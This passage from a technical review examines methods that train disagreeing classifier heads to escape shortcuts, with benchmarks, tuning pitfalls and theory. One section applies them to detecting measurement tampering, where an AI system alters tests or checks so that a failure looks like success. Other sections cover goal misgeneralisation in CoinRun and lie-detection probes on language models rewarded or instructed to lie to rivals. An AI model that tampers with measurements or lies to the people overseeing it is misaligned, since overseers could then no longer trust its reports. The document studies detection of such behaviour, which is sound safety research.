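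Each column comes from a separately trained model, so the fall does not measure how badly one trained model generalises. In the second model's training, the unlabelled images no longer resembled the test images, and they were also less useful for guiding the model. A frog is neither a car nor a truck, so there is no correct way for a digit classifier and a vehicle classifier to disagree about it. Freezing the model that scored 73.3% and testing it on cars and trucks from a third source would separate these two effects.

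Accuracy on the coloured digits was almost the same in both versions, 90.2% in the first and 90.1% in the second, but the second task was easier. The first used all ten digits. For the second, Pagliardini and colleagues removed the digits 5 to 9 from the labelled and test images and used them as the unlabelled data, which left only five classes to tell apart. Ordinary training scored 12.3% on the first task and 27.1% on the second, so some accuracy was probably lost in transfer despite the nearly equal scores.

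### Natural shifts

Researchers built most of these datasets so that one known shortcut would fail. Data from different hospitals, or different kinds of picture, are more realistic because nobody designed the differences. But the results are harder to interpret, since accuracy can rise without anyone knowing which feature a head has started or stopped using.

The best results are on Camelyon17, a large collection of tissue images that look somewhat different from hospital to hospital. Lee and colleagues trained DivDis on 455,954 labelled images and 600,030 unlabelled ones, and it reached 90.4% on the test hospital. The best of five other methods that use unlabelled data reached 86.7%. The unlabelled images were the dataset's official validation images, which Pagliardini and colleagues explain come from different hospitals than the test images. DivDis's 90.4% is therefore also a transfer result,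 and is most comparable to D-BAT's 88.8%, not its 93.1%.

These gains matter in practice, but they are weaker evidence of separation than the clothing result. Neither group identified a shortcut in the tissue images or showed that only one of the heads relied on it. For D-BAT, the best weight on the disagreement term was one millionth. A term that small can change the second model only where the labels barely constrain it, so it is hard to be confident that the improvement came from a newly learned feature. Repeating the runs with the weight at zero and the same selection procedure would show how much the term contributed.

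D-BAT made almost no difference on Office-Home, where the task is to recognise 65 kinds of household object. Pagliardini and colleagues trained on labelled product pictures and clip art, and tested on ordinary photographs.

| Unlabelled images | Ordinary model | Best D-BAT model | Ordinary ensemble | D-BAT ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 50.4% | 51.1% | 52.0% | 52.7% |
| Artworks | 51.7% | 51.7% | 53.9% | 54.5% |

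The single models differ by less than the variation between runs. A likely reason is that Office-Home has no single strong shortcut. A chair that looks different in clip art and in a photograph is harder to recognise, but there may not be two rules that fit the labels equally well. Disagreement between heads was meant for cases where two such rules exist, and can't be expected to solve the harder recognition problem.

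#### Portraits and tuning labels

DivDis had its worst benchmark result on the standard celebrity portraits, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the labelled data include some blond men. Its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for JTT, but the researchers used group labels to choose JTT's settings. The table compares results when they chose settings by worst-group accuracy, which needs labels for both hair and gender, with results when they chose them by average accuracy. Like JTT, LfF emphasises examples on which the shortcut fails.

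| Worst-group accuracy on | DivDis | JTT | LfF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, tuned by worst group | 85.6% | 86.7% | 78.0% |
| Birds, tuned by average | 81.0% | 62.5% | 44.1% |
| Portraits, tuned by worst group | 55.0% | 81.1% | 77.2% |
| Portraits, tuned by average | 55.0% | 40.6% | 24.4% |

JTT reaches 81.1% accuracy on the portraits when it has group labels, far ahead of DivDis. It loses half of that accuracy without the labels, which makes DivDis the better method. The relevant comparison depends on whether an engineer already has labels for the shortcut, and one who does has little reason to use DivDis on these portraits. In either case, DivDis's accuracy in the worst group was only 55.0%, so it had hardly learned hair colour independently of gender.

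### Labels used to pick the winner

The same concern applies to the choice of head. Many published results assume a perfect choice or use test labels to choose the head. Pagliardini and colleagues pick whichever of their two models is more accurate on validation labels. For the digits and stacked images, those labels come from images in which the shortcut is random, so even their transfer results use labels from outside the source data.

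Part of the resulting inflation is luck. Suppose every head guesses at random, independently of the others, and the researchers report the best one.

| Number of heads | Expected best score on 100 test images | Expected best score on 10,000 test images |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 50.3% |
| 10 | 58% | 50.8% |
| 96 | 62% | 51.2% |

A worthless model can look useful by chance when there are many models to choose from, such as the 96 in Teney and colleagues' largest collection, and few test images. There is little risk of this with two heads and a large test set. Choosing the head on one labelled set and measuring it on another removes the problem.

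The best head may also be hard to find without labels. If one head scores 90% and the other 50%, someone choosing at random can expect 70%. Reporting 90% is reasonable when a few labels would identify the better head, as they usually do for two clearly different heads, but less reasonable for a large collection or for heads with similar scores. On the collages, researchers take the best score for each of the four concepts separately, so an engineer who wanted one concept would first have to find the right model for it.

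#### Choosing the settings

Labels can also affect a result when researchers use them to choose the disagreement weight or decide when to stop training. On the standard bird photographs, Pagliardini and colleagues report an average accuracy of 88.7% for D-BAT, against 86.0% for ordinary training, whereas Daniels and colleagues report 60.2% for D-BAT. Pagliardini's group trained for 300 passes through the data with a disagreement weight of 0.0001, which they chose using labelled validation photographs with balanced backgrounds. Daniels's group trained each model for fewer than five passes with a weight of 0.15, chosen without target labels. Because the training lengths and tuning labels differed, neither score can be taken as D-BAT's accuracy in general.

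Daniels and colleagues tried to choose settings without target labels by adding the loss on held-out source labels to the disagreement loss on held-out target images. Across five datasets, this total was almost perfectly correlated with ACE's accuracy on the test data. For DivDis and D-BAT, it predicted accuracy well only when the mix rate suited the method.

Held-out source loss alone was a good guide to target error for D-BAT but nearly useless for DivDis. For ACE it was misleading, because runs with lower source loss tended to make more errors on the target data. Stopping ACE at the lowest source loss, as is usual in ordinary training, would tend to keep the worse heads.

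### A checklist for a claim of separation

1. Work out what a trivial solution would score. On HappyFaces, two copies of one classifier get 0.75. On the birds, a constant answer gets about 79% on average.
2. Look for the accuracy in every combination of concept and shortcut, along with the variation between training runs. On the standard birds, the worst-group accuracy of ACE with a bound of 0.1 had a standard deviation of almost 13 points.
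3. Check that the researchers measured every head on every named concept, including the heads that nobody plans to use.
4. Ask whether the result survives when the concept and the shortcut trade places.
5. Treat heat maps and probes as hints about which feature to test. Then change that feature in the image and see whether the prediction changes.
6. Find out where the test data came from. If the same source supplied the unlabelled training images, the result doesn't yet show transfer.
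7. List every label that influenced the choice of head, the weight on disagreement and the stopping point. If some came from the test data, look for a second result without them.
8. Compare the mix rate and the network with those in the intended use, since a method can do well with one combination and fail with another.
9. Check that rival methods had the same tuning labels, a suitable number of models and enough training.
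10. For a natural shift, look for evidence that a specific feature explains the gain, such as a larger improvement for patients without a drain than for patients with one.

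## Trials in reinforcement learning and language-model oversight

Researchers have tried the approach on two problems outside the standard classification benchmarks. Daniels and colleagues used separated heads to check whether an AI system's apparent success was real. The company Aligned AI used ACE to work out which goal a game-playing agent should pursue.

### Measurement tampering detection

Engineers often reward an AI system for good measurements because they can't observe the outcome directly. A system rewarded when its code passes a set of tests, for example, could also earn the reward by altering the tests. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research use the term measurement tampering for cases where a system manipulates several measurements to make a bad outcome look good. They built four text datasets for testing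 ways to detect it.

The simplest dataset consists of short Python programs about a vault that starts with a diamond in it. A "protector" and a "robber" each run some code, and three measurements then check the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its printed contents include the word "Diamond". In one program, the robber removes the diamond, but an equally hard rock remains and the protector has rewritten the shine and printed-contents checks to give the expected answers. This is a fake positive, because all three measurements are positive even though the diamond is gone. In a real positive, the diamond is there too.

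Each dataset has a trusted set, where the measurements always match the truth, and an untrusted set, where they sometimes don't. The problem therefore has the same form as the cows and camels:

| Term | Diamond dataset |
|---|---|
| Intended concept | the diamond is in the vault |
| Shortcut | all three measurements are positive |
| Source data | trusted programs |
| Target data | untrusted programs |
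| Mix rate | the share of fake positives, 10% |

The four datasets differ in size and in how often tampering succeeds. The last column is a share of the untrusted training data.

| Dataset | Outcome to detect | Training examples | Fake positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | the diamond is still there | 25,000 | 10% |
| Generated stories | an AI's plan meets a profit target | 3,825 | about 15% |
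| Text properties | a text meets a stated condition | 5,313 | about 3% |
| Function correctness | a program is correct | 113,560 | 5% |

Roger and colleagues built the discrepancies into these examples themselves, and no AI system tampered with anything to produce them. For the stories, both the truth and the measurements are GPT-4's answers to questions about the plot. A detector's score is its area under the ROC curve (AUROC) for telling real positives from fake ones.

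#### How ACE did

Daniels and colleagues tested ACE and DivDis with eight random seeds, using two small language models: CodeGen-350M for the diamond programs and Pythia-1B for the stories. They set ACE's lower bound on the mix rate at 0.1, close to their estimate of about 10% fake positives.

They also changed ACE's disagreement loss to fit the task. In these data, the measurements can be positive when the diamond is gone but are almost never negative when it is there. ACE therefore needs only one list of examples, on which it trains one head towards "no diamond" and the other towards "positive measurements". This asymmetry also identifies the right head without labels.

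Probing for evidence of tampering, a method from Roger and colleagues' original benchmark, was the best detector on both datasets. It trains a probe to distinguish trusted examples from untrusted ones whose measurements contradict one another. Such contradictions suggest a failed attempt at tampering, and the hope is that the probe will also detect successful attempts. In Daniels and colleagues' runs, it scored 0.985 on the diamonds and 0.961 on the stories. ACE came within 0.01 of it on the diamonds. On the stories, ACE scored lower than the probe but well above two simple baselines, one trained only on trusted examples and the other trained to predict the measurements. DivDis also beat the baselines on both datasets but trailed ACE, especially on the stories.

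DivDis's loss suits this task poorly. In the diamond data, 40% of untrusted examples are real positives, 10% are fake positives and the rest have at least one negative measurement. The correct pair of heads has a mutual information of 0.42, but the loss is lowest when mutual information is zero. Independent heads would disagree on half the examples, while the correct pair disagrees on only a tenth. In many of the independent heads' disagreements, the measurements would have to be negative even though the diamond was present.

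The tamper probe's scores were higher than the 0.95 and 0.86 that Roger and colleagues reported. Daniels and colleagues suspect that small differences in the model that predicts the measurements explain the gap, and they warn against comparing the results directly. On the stories, the same technique scored 0.10 higher in Daniels and colleagues' runs than in Roger and colleagues', so a ranking of methods based on one group's runs is tentative.

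#### What ACE did without

The tamper probe relies on contradictions among the measurements on untrusted examples, whereas ACE treats those examples as unlabelled. Daniels and colleagues suggest that this could help against a system so capable that it never leaves traces of a failed attempt, because the tamper probe would then have nothing to learn from.

Daniels and colleagues did not test this case, since they used neither the text-properties dataset nor the function-correctness dataset, the two in which, according to Roger and colleagues, failed tampering leaves no strong evidence. It is also unclear whether ACE did entirely without the untrusted measurements. The benchmark's procedure first trains a language model to predict measurements on both trusted and untrusted examples. Daniels and colleagues also trained such a predictor, but do not say whether ACE started from it. If it did,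 the network had already learned from the untrusted measurements, even though ACE's own loss did not use them.

#### From easy cases to hard ones

The trusted examples are also easier than the untrusted ones. For the diamond programs, Roger and colleagues wrote 29 easy code templates and 76 hard ones, and used only the easy ones in trusted programs. The trusted stories are in simple English. This difference is realistic, since people can vouch for the measurements only when they understand what the system did. But it gives the heads another way to disagree. A head could follow the measurements on simple programs and predict "no diamond" on complicated ones, without learning anything about diamonds.

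ACE scored high on the diamonds, so its head did not simply do this. If it had, complicated real positives would have scored as badly as fake ones. But this is still a risk. On the stories, Roger and colleagues found that classifiers trained on the trusted set alone could score well below 0.5, meaning they tended to rank fake positives above real ones. Daniels and colleagues suggest combining ACE with methods that make a network's internal features more alike across the two sets.

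Redwood Research has since described tampering detection as a special case of the problem of training a strong model on labels from a weaker one. *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* argues that this case is more likely to be solvable than the general problem.

### CoinRun

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids monsters and lava, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. Getting the coin and going right earned the same reward, so training on these levels could not distinguish the two goals. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal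 misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues at Aligned AI (2023) tried to separate the two goals in *CoinRun* without any rewards from the new levels. Their procedure had five steps.

1. Train an agent on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, and record which situations earn a reward.
2. Let it explore 50 levels with randomly placed coins, moving mainly right, and save the first 50 time steps of each without any reward information.
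3. Use ACE to compare the new images with the labelled ones and produce two candidate reward functions.
4. Show a person a high-scoring image for each candidate and ask which shows success.
5. Train the agent for another 100,000 steps in the new levels, with the chosen function supplying the reward.

One candidate rewarded reaching the end, and the other rewarded getting the coin. A second version of the agent, called prudent, maximised the average of the two without putting the question to a person. The researchers then tested the agents, along with a simple program that always moved or jumped right, on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins.

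| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always goes right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% |
| ACE agent, after one human answer | 71.70% |

The standard agent did only slightly better than always going right, probably because it avoided more hazards. In one level it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin behind it, while the ACE agent turned back for the coin. The prudent agent may have scored lower because it had to reach the end of the level and then return for the coin to get both rewards. This would be the case if taking the coin ends the level, as in Langosco and colleagues' version.

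Armstrong and colleagues describe the gain as more than fourfold because the ACE agent beat the always-right program by 16.2 points, while the standard agent beat it by 3.6. The ACE agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. The paper doesn't include an agent trained with true rewards on random coins, which would have shown how many of those levels were too hard. The sampling error is only about 0.2 points because there were so many test levels, but the paper gives one figure per agent and doesn't report variation between training runs. The ACE agent also had extra practice in the new levels. This was very little compared with the original 200 million training steps, but giving the standard agent the same practice with a reward for going right would have shown whether it mattered.

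#### What was published

The paper gives the training lengths, the form of the input, the number of levels and the success rates, but it calls ACE "a proprietary algorithm" and omits the loss function and the network that learned the two rewards. Kahn reported in *Fortune* (*A one-year-old U.K. startup says it's achieved a major breakthrough*, 2023) that a patent was pending and that Armstrong had seen good progress with half as many new levels. The 2025 paper by Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues gives a loss for ACE, but only for image and text classifiers, and it does not say whether the CoinRun agent used the same loss.

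In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), other researchers reproduced the original failure in agents trained with the coin at the end of the level. Nobody seems to have published an independent reproduction of Aligned AI's remedy, so the company is the only source for the 71.7% figure.

A later experiment suggests why it may matter that ACE learned from images. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help. Methods based on an agent's internal state asked only after the agent had made mistakes, and tests suggested that this state did not represent the coin. If so, a new head attached to such an agent would have no coin feature to use, however strongly training pushed it to differ. ACE avoided this problem if its reward functions learned directly from the images.

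#### Rewarding a few exceptions

Simpler remedies exist if engineers can reward the agent in even a few unusual levels. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of it. *Goal Misgeneralization* reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of a level learned to find them throughout the level. These agents were all rewarded in some levels where the coin was not in its usual place, but Aligned AI's agent never was.

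A few exceptions in the training data aren't always enough to teach an agent the intended goal. In a maze game where the agent has to find a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese within a region around one corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests a way to use rare exceptions more effectively in a similar maze, by having the training process select the levels where the agent falls furthest short of what it could achieve. This increased the share of levels where the cheese was not in the corner, and in some cases the agent learned to seek the cheese. Choosing training levels at random gave low scores however large the region was.

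### Reward models with many heads

More recent trials on larger language models have mostly attached many heads to a reward model. Lee, Williams and colleagues, who trained their 100 reweighted heads without a disagreement loss, also tested them on two preferences that often conflict. Some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. The table shows how often each model agreed with the raters.

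| Model | Helpful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 100 heads, equal weights | 66.3% | 50.9% |
| Heads reweighted for helpfulness | 68.4% | 51.2% |
| Heads reweighted for harmlessness | 64.2% | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned for helpfulness | 73.0% | 32.6% |
| Fine-tuned for harmlessness | 32.1% | 73.3% |

The fine-tuned models show that the two preferences are close to opposites on these data. Reweighting the heads for harmlessness gained 6.8 points over equal weights, about 30% of the gain from fine-tuning. The heads therefore differed usefully, but no weighting found from the labels came close to the model fine-tuned for harmlessness. On a general benchmark, choosing weights with ten labels for each type of data raised an eight-billion-parameter reward model's score from 94.0% to 95.0%, while weights chosen with the test answers reached 97.2%.

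*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes a reward model with ten heads on frozen layers, which needs about a tenth of the storage of ten separate models. The researchers used the spread of the heads' scores to estimate uncertainty, not to find a head that had learned a different feature.

Averaging such heads does not remove a shortcut they all share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a language model trained against a growing ensemble approaches the behaviour that the ensemble's mean reward favours. This is the intended behaviour if the members' errors cancel out, but if every member overrates long answers, the mean does too. The paper notes that researchers often tune all the members from one base model, which makes shared errors more likely. A disagreement loss might break up those errors, but nobody seems to have published a test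 of one on a reward model of this size.

### Truth probes trained on ambiguous labels

Lie-detection probes have the same problem with ambiguous labels. Researchers hope these probes will reveal when a language model represents the truth internally but outputs something else. If the training examples contain only honest answers, "what is true" and "what the model is supposed to answer" have identical labels.

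*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) creates this situation deliberately. A prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and either an ally or a rival asks for it. The model is supposed to tell the ally the truth and the rival the opposite. A probe trained only on ally conversations can't distinguish the true bit from the prescribed answer, because the two always match there. In rival conversations they are always opposite, so the probe's scores for detecting them must add up to 1.

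Jayabahu trained one set of probes on ally conversations and another on both ally and rival conversations, with the true bit as the label. The last two columns give their AUROC for the true bit on rival conversations.

| Language model | Lied to rivals | Ally-only probe | Probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded for lying to rivals | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded for lying to rivals | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
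| Llama-3.1-8B, gave every rival the same answer | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed to lie to rivals | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |

The last column shows that the true bit was still available in the model's features, so the score of 0.006 is not evidence that the model had hidden the truth. The ally-only probe got that score by ranking the rival conversations almost exactly backwards, as a probe for the prescribed answer would. The third row shows that ambiguous labels don't always produce this result. Both Llama models started from the same base, yet their ally-only probes mostly followed different concepts.

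Small changes in training can also change what a probe learns. Jayabahu fitted two probes to ally conversations, each under a different system prompt, then tested both on the same rival conversations under one of those prompts. One probe scored 0.080 on the rival conversations and the other 0.986, a difference that held-out ally conversations did not reveal because both probes were perfect on them.

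The probes trained on both ally and rival conversations had labels for the rival cases and about twice as many examples, so their success does not show that disagreement training would work without those labels. A direct test would train two heads on labelled ally conversations and make them disagree on unlabelled rival ones. The true bit and the prescribed answer differ in every rival conversation, which is the mix rate that suits D-BAT. However, the prompt states the bit, so a probe may only be detecting a stored copy of it. In a version where the models had to infer the bit, none of them lied reliably.

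Training data also matters for more realistic lie detectors. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight published probes on conversations in which a model plays a character who holds false beliefs. Because all eight probes are linear, the paper treats this mainly as a comparison of their training sets, some of which separate lying from other concepts better than others.

### Size of the tested models

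All these language models are small by current standards. The largest open models now have around a trillion parameters.

| Trial | Parameters |
|---|---|
| ACE and DivDis on diamonds | 350 million |
| ACE and DivDis on stories | 1 billion |
| Reweighted reward models | 2 and 8 billion |
| Truth probes | 3 to 32 billion |

The only two trials here that used a disagreement loss on language models also used the smallest models, about 3,000 and 1,000 times smaller than the largest open ones. Larger models could help or hurt. On Roger and colleagues' function-correctness dataset, a two-billion-parameter model predicted both the test results and the programs' correctness poorly, which they give as the main reason every detection method did badly. A larger model would probably represent the programs better and give the heads more useful features, but it would also distinguish trusted from untrusted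 examples more easily, which would give the heads an easier way to disagree without learning whether the outcome was real.

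## Why heads can disagree without learning the intended concept

Heads can fit every source label, disagree on the target data as the loss requires, and still be useless. One cause is a mix rate that doesn't suit the loss. The other causes lie in the network or in differences between the datasets that the engineers did not consider.

### More ways to disagree than concepts

A set of $n$ unlabelled photographs with two classes has $2^n$ possible labellings. A large network could fit almost any of them while still classifying the source data perfectly. Very few of these labellings are much more accurate than chance. About 3% of them are right on at least 60 of 100 photographs, and fewer than one in a billion are right on at least 600 of 1,000.

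Making the heads disagree doesn't solve this problem. Proposition 2 of Benoit and colleagues shows that $n$ target examples allow $2n - 1$ labellings that never do better than chance, and any two of these labellings agree on at most half of the examples.

Suppose four target photographs all show cows, so the true labels are 1111. The seven labellings are 0000, 1100, 0011, 1010, 0101, 1001 and 0110. 0000 is wrong about every photograph, and each of the other six is right about two.

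Two heads can minimise the disagreement loss of D-BAT or DivDis even when each head is right on only half the photographs. Heads that answer 1100 and 0011 on the four photographs disagree on every one, so they can reach the minimum of D-BAT's loss. Heads that answer 1100 and 1010 give each of the four combinations of answers once, so their mutual information is zero, which is the minimum for DivDis.

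The proof uses a Hadamard code, a set of $2n$ strings of $n$ binary digits in which any two differ in at least half of their places. One way to build such a code is to start with the strings 0 and 1 and repeatedly double their length. Each round extends every string in two ways, by repeating it and by adding a copy with its digits flipped. The first round gives 00, 01, 11 and 10, and the second gives the seven labellings above plus 1111. If the true labels are different, say 1100, flipping the last two digits of every string turns 1111 into 1100 without changing the number of places in which any two strings differ. Removing the true labelling leaves $2n - 1$ others.

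Benoit and colleagues state the result for any number of examples, but Hadamard codes exist only for some lengths. With three photographs, the largest such set has three labellings instead of five. This doesn't affect the argument, because the codes exist for every power of two. A similar result holds for more classes if their number is prime. With three classes and nine photographs, there are 26 labellings, each right about at most three photographs.

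The proposition shows that such heads exist, but not that training finds them. Pagliardini and colleagues give a practical reason to worry that deep networks can disagree too easily. On a plane task, they generated unlabelled data by searching near each labelled point for one on which two models would disagree. They report that this does not work for deep networks on complex inputs such as images. These networks are so sensitive to tiny changes that the search can usually produce disagreement without involving a different concept.

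### Natural patterns that nobody intended

Trained heads do not label the target data at random. Benoit and colleagues showed this with an agreement score, which measures how well a labelling suits a type of network. They trained two new networks, from different random starts, on a head's labels for the unlabelled data, then measured how often the two agreed on other images. If the labelling follows a pattern that this type of network learns easily, both networks should learn it and the score should be high.

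They calculated the score for two datasets, the bird photographs and CIFAR-10, using networks without pretraining. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, which they divided into two groups of five. From these they chose source images on which another, unrelated labelling always matched the true one, and target images on which it matched half the time.

| Labelling | CIFAR-10 agreement score | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Birds agreement score | Birds worst-group accuracy |
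|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 0.83 | 100% | 0.84 | 100% |
| Random on target data | 0.63 | 50% | 0.55 | 50% |
| D-BAT head | 0.82 | 60.1% | 0.89 | 25.3% |
| DivDis head | 0.81 | 57.3% | 0.91 | 28.9% |

The heads' agreement scores were close to or higher than those of the true labels, but the heads mostly failed to learn the intended concept. The DivDis result on CIFAR-10 can't be explained by the mix rate, which was 0.5, the rate at which DivDis should do best.

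Starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet greatly improved worst-group accuracy on the bird data, to 59.1% for D-BAT and 81.3% for DivDis, although the agreement score fell slightly, to 0.86 for both. Success therefore depends on the network being biased towards features that include the intended concept. A high agreement score does not show that the network has this bias, so an engineer still needs to check with target labels or by examining which features the head uses.

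### Architecture and pretraining

Benoit and colleagues then compared ten combinations of network design and pretraining on two tasks. They measured worst-group accuracy on the bird photographs with complete correlation, and average accuracy on Office-Home, the set of household objects. ResNet50 is a convolutional network, and ViT is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and processes them as a sequence. MoCo, MAE and DINO are methods for pretraining on images without labels. The table shows six of the ten combinations.

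| Network and pretraining | Birds: ordinary | Birds: D-BAT | Birds: DivDis | Objects: ordinary | Objects: D-BAT | Objects: DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet labels | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% | 58.3% | 58.2% | 55.9% |
| ViT, ImageNet labels | 33.1% | 57.2% | 22.7% | 75.9% | 79.2% | 70.7% |
| ResNet50, MoCo | 35.6% | 36.1% | 49.4% | 25.2% | 27.1% | 28.3% |
| ViT, MAE | 11.9% | 55.5% | 38.9% | 61.2% | 61.9% | 47.9% |
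| ViT, DINO | 9.2% | 47.6% | 11.2% | 55.5% | 61.6% | 10.3% |
| ResNet50, none | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% | 10.4% | 9.5% | 7.0% |

The best combination outperformed the second-best by between about 10 points, for D-BAT on birds, and 21 points, for DivDis on birds. No combination was best on both datasets. Among models pretrained with ImageNet labels, ResNet50 performed best on birds and ViT on household objects, regardless of the disagreement loss.

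The choice of pretrained network matters for different reasons on the two datasets. On household objects, ordinary training ranks the networks in almost the same order as D-BAT, with a gap of nearly 15 points between its best two. Most of the sensitivity there comes from some networks being better image classifiers than others. On birds, the networks differ in how much they gain from disagreement. Under ordinary training, ResNet50 scored 35.6% when pretrained with MoCo and 30.1% when pretrained with ImageNet labels. D-BAT raised the first score by half a point and the second by almost 38 points, which an engineer couldn't have predicted from the ordinary scores.

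ImageNet accuracy is also a poor guide to which network to use. Of the networks Benoit and colleagues compared, MAE had the best ImageNet accuracy but was well behind the best network in all four tests. DINO had the third-best ImageNet accuracy, and DivDis failed on both datasets when used with it.

The pretraining labels seem to matter in their own right. DivDis scored between 20.4% and 49.4% on birds with three ResNet50s pretrained without labels, and 70.5% with one pretrained on ImageNet's labels. ImageNet has classes for many bird species, so training on its labels probably taught the network to recognise birds in a way that transferred.

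Limited tuning may exaggerate some of the gaps. Benoit and colleagues used one optimiser and one learning rate for every network, although vision transformers often need different settings from convolutional networks. They also tried only two disagreement weights for D-BAT and three for DivDis. This could explain some of the very low scores, such as DivDis with DINO, but probably not the whole pattern.

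### Adding more heads

Adding more heads did little to help when two missed the intended concept. Benoit and colleagues tested this using the second-best network for each method and dataset. On the birds, D-BAT's best head stayed at 57.1% from two heads to five. This figure can't fall, because it is the best score so far, but the heads added after the second scored 45.0%, 45.5% and 44.5%. DivDis scored 49.4% with two heads and 48.4% with five, and its best result in between was 51.7%. Scores on household objects changed just as little.

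DivDis's worst-group accuracy on birds fell as the number of heads rose to 64. Benoit and colleagues suspect this is because the loss is averaged over all pairs of heads. With 64 heads there are 2,016 pairs, so one pair of identical heads barely raises the average. They suggest penalising the most similar pair instead, but did not test this.

This seems to conflict with what Lee and colleagues claim, that enough heads can cover the alternatives. Their evidence is the 20 linear heads on the plane task. The boundaries that fit the labels there differ only in their angle, which ranges from 0 to 90 degrees, so 20 heads can cover them in steps of about five degrees. If the boundary could vary in ten independent ways, the same spacing would take $20^{10}$ heads, or about ten trillion. Images allow far more variation, so the extra heads can help only if training steers them towards useful features.

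More heads can still help when their predictions are averaged. Pagliardini and colleagues found that ensembles of up to five D-BAT models beat ordinary ensembles on the standard birds dataset and on a dataset of household objects.

### Unlabelled data that suit only one network

Different networks can learn different shortcuts from the same source data. The mix rate depends on the network as well as the data, because it measures disagreement with whichever shortcut the network has learned. Benoit and colleagues based an experiment on this, using CIFAR-10, D-BAT and two networks, ResNet18 and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The MLP is a simpler design with no built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels are related.

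The true labels again divided the ten classes into two groups of five. Benoit and colleagues added two artificial labellings, one that the MLP learns most readily and one that ResNet18 does. They kept about 12,000 source images on which all three labellings agree, so each network could fit the source labels with the pattern it learns most readily. They then chose two sets of unlabelled images.

| Unlabelled images | MLP's pattern matches the true labels on | ResNet18's pattern matches the true labels on | MLP accuracy | ResNet18 accuracy |
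|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | none | half | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| Second set | half | none | 55.4% | 77.0% |

In the first set of unlabelled images, D-BAT's first MLP learns a pattern that is wrong on every image, so a second MLP that always disagrees with it gives the true labels. The first ResNet18 learns the other pattern, which is right on half the images, so a second ResNet18 that always disagrees with it is wrong on half. The second set reverses the two cases. The source data and the method stayed the same, so the choice of unlabelled images alone determined which network worked. When Benoit and colleagues gradually changed the images from one set to the other, the two networks' accuracies changed gradually and crossed.

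A second experiment with a vision transformer and ResNet18 showed a weaker effect. The transformer scored 76.4% on images that suited it and 68.1% on images that did not, while ResNet18 scored 79.0% and 58.1%. The transformer's score dropped by about eight points, much less than the MLP's drop of 34.

These are deliberately extreme cases. Benoit and colleagues used each trained network's predictions to refine the pattern it preferred, and they compare this to an adversarial attack. They tested only D-BAT. They expect DivDis to depend on the network too, but its loss suits a mix rate of 0.5, so it might favour the opposite network.

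The experiment still suggests that an engineer can't assume a mix rate estimated for one network holds for another. Measuring the ordinary classifier's error on a few random target labels, and repeating this whenever the network changes, would catch the largest mismatches.

### Recognising the dataset instead of the concept

Target photographs usually differ from source photographs in ways unrelated to any concept, such as the camera, lighting or file compression. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that a D-BAT model can disagree by recognising these differences instead of learning another feature. DivDis does not reward a head for reversing its answers on target photographs, but it is also vulnerable. If the target camera made every picture slightly warmer, a head could classify by background in cool pictures and by an unrelated feature, such as sharpness, in warm ones. It would fit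 every source label, and its answers on the target data could be independent of the background, even though it never used the animal.

Daniels and colleagues list the same weakness as one of ACE's two fundamental limitations, even though ACE requires fewer disagreements. Its heads may disagree because of unrelated features, provided they still do well on the source labels.

A labelled target photograph of a cow on grass can expose this failure, because the animal and background heads should both classify it correctly, as they do in the source data. If a head gets such photographs wrong only when they come from the target set, it is probably responding to which dataset they came from. Engineers can also check without target labels by giving the source photographs the target camera's colour and compression and running the heads again. If a head's answers change, they do not depend on the animal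 alone.

#### Aligning the two datasets

Daniels and colleagues suggest a remedy from domain adaptation, which studies how to adapt a classifier to unlabelled data from a new setting. They would train the network with a penalty on differences between its internal features for source and target data, so that the heads have less information about which dataset an image came from.

Complete alignment of the source and target features would defeat the purpose, because the network body would have to lose information about the animal, the background or both. Under complete correlation, the source data contain no cows on sand, but the target data do. If the features encode both animal and background, they must therefore be distributed differently in the two datasets.

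Even partial alignment can hinder separation. CORAL, a standard method, makes the correlations among internal features similar in the two datasets. Suppose one feature is $+1$ for cows and $-1$ for camels, another is $+1$ for grass and $-1$ for sand, and each feature takes its two values equally often. The correlation between the features is 1 in the source data and $1 - 2r$ in the target data, where $r$ is the mix rate. When $r = 0.2$, the target correlation is 0.6, so CORAL would penalise a network that had represented both features correctly.

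Pagliardini and colleagues similarly object that alignment does not rule out the shortcut, because on coloured digits, a classifier that uses only colour can have features that look the same in both datasets.

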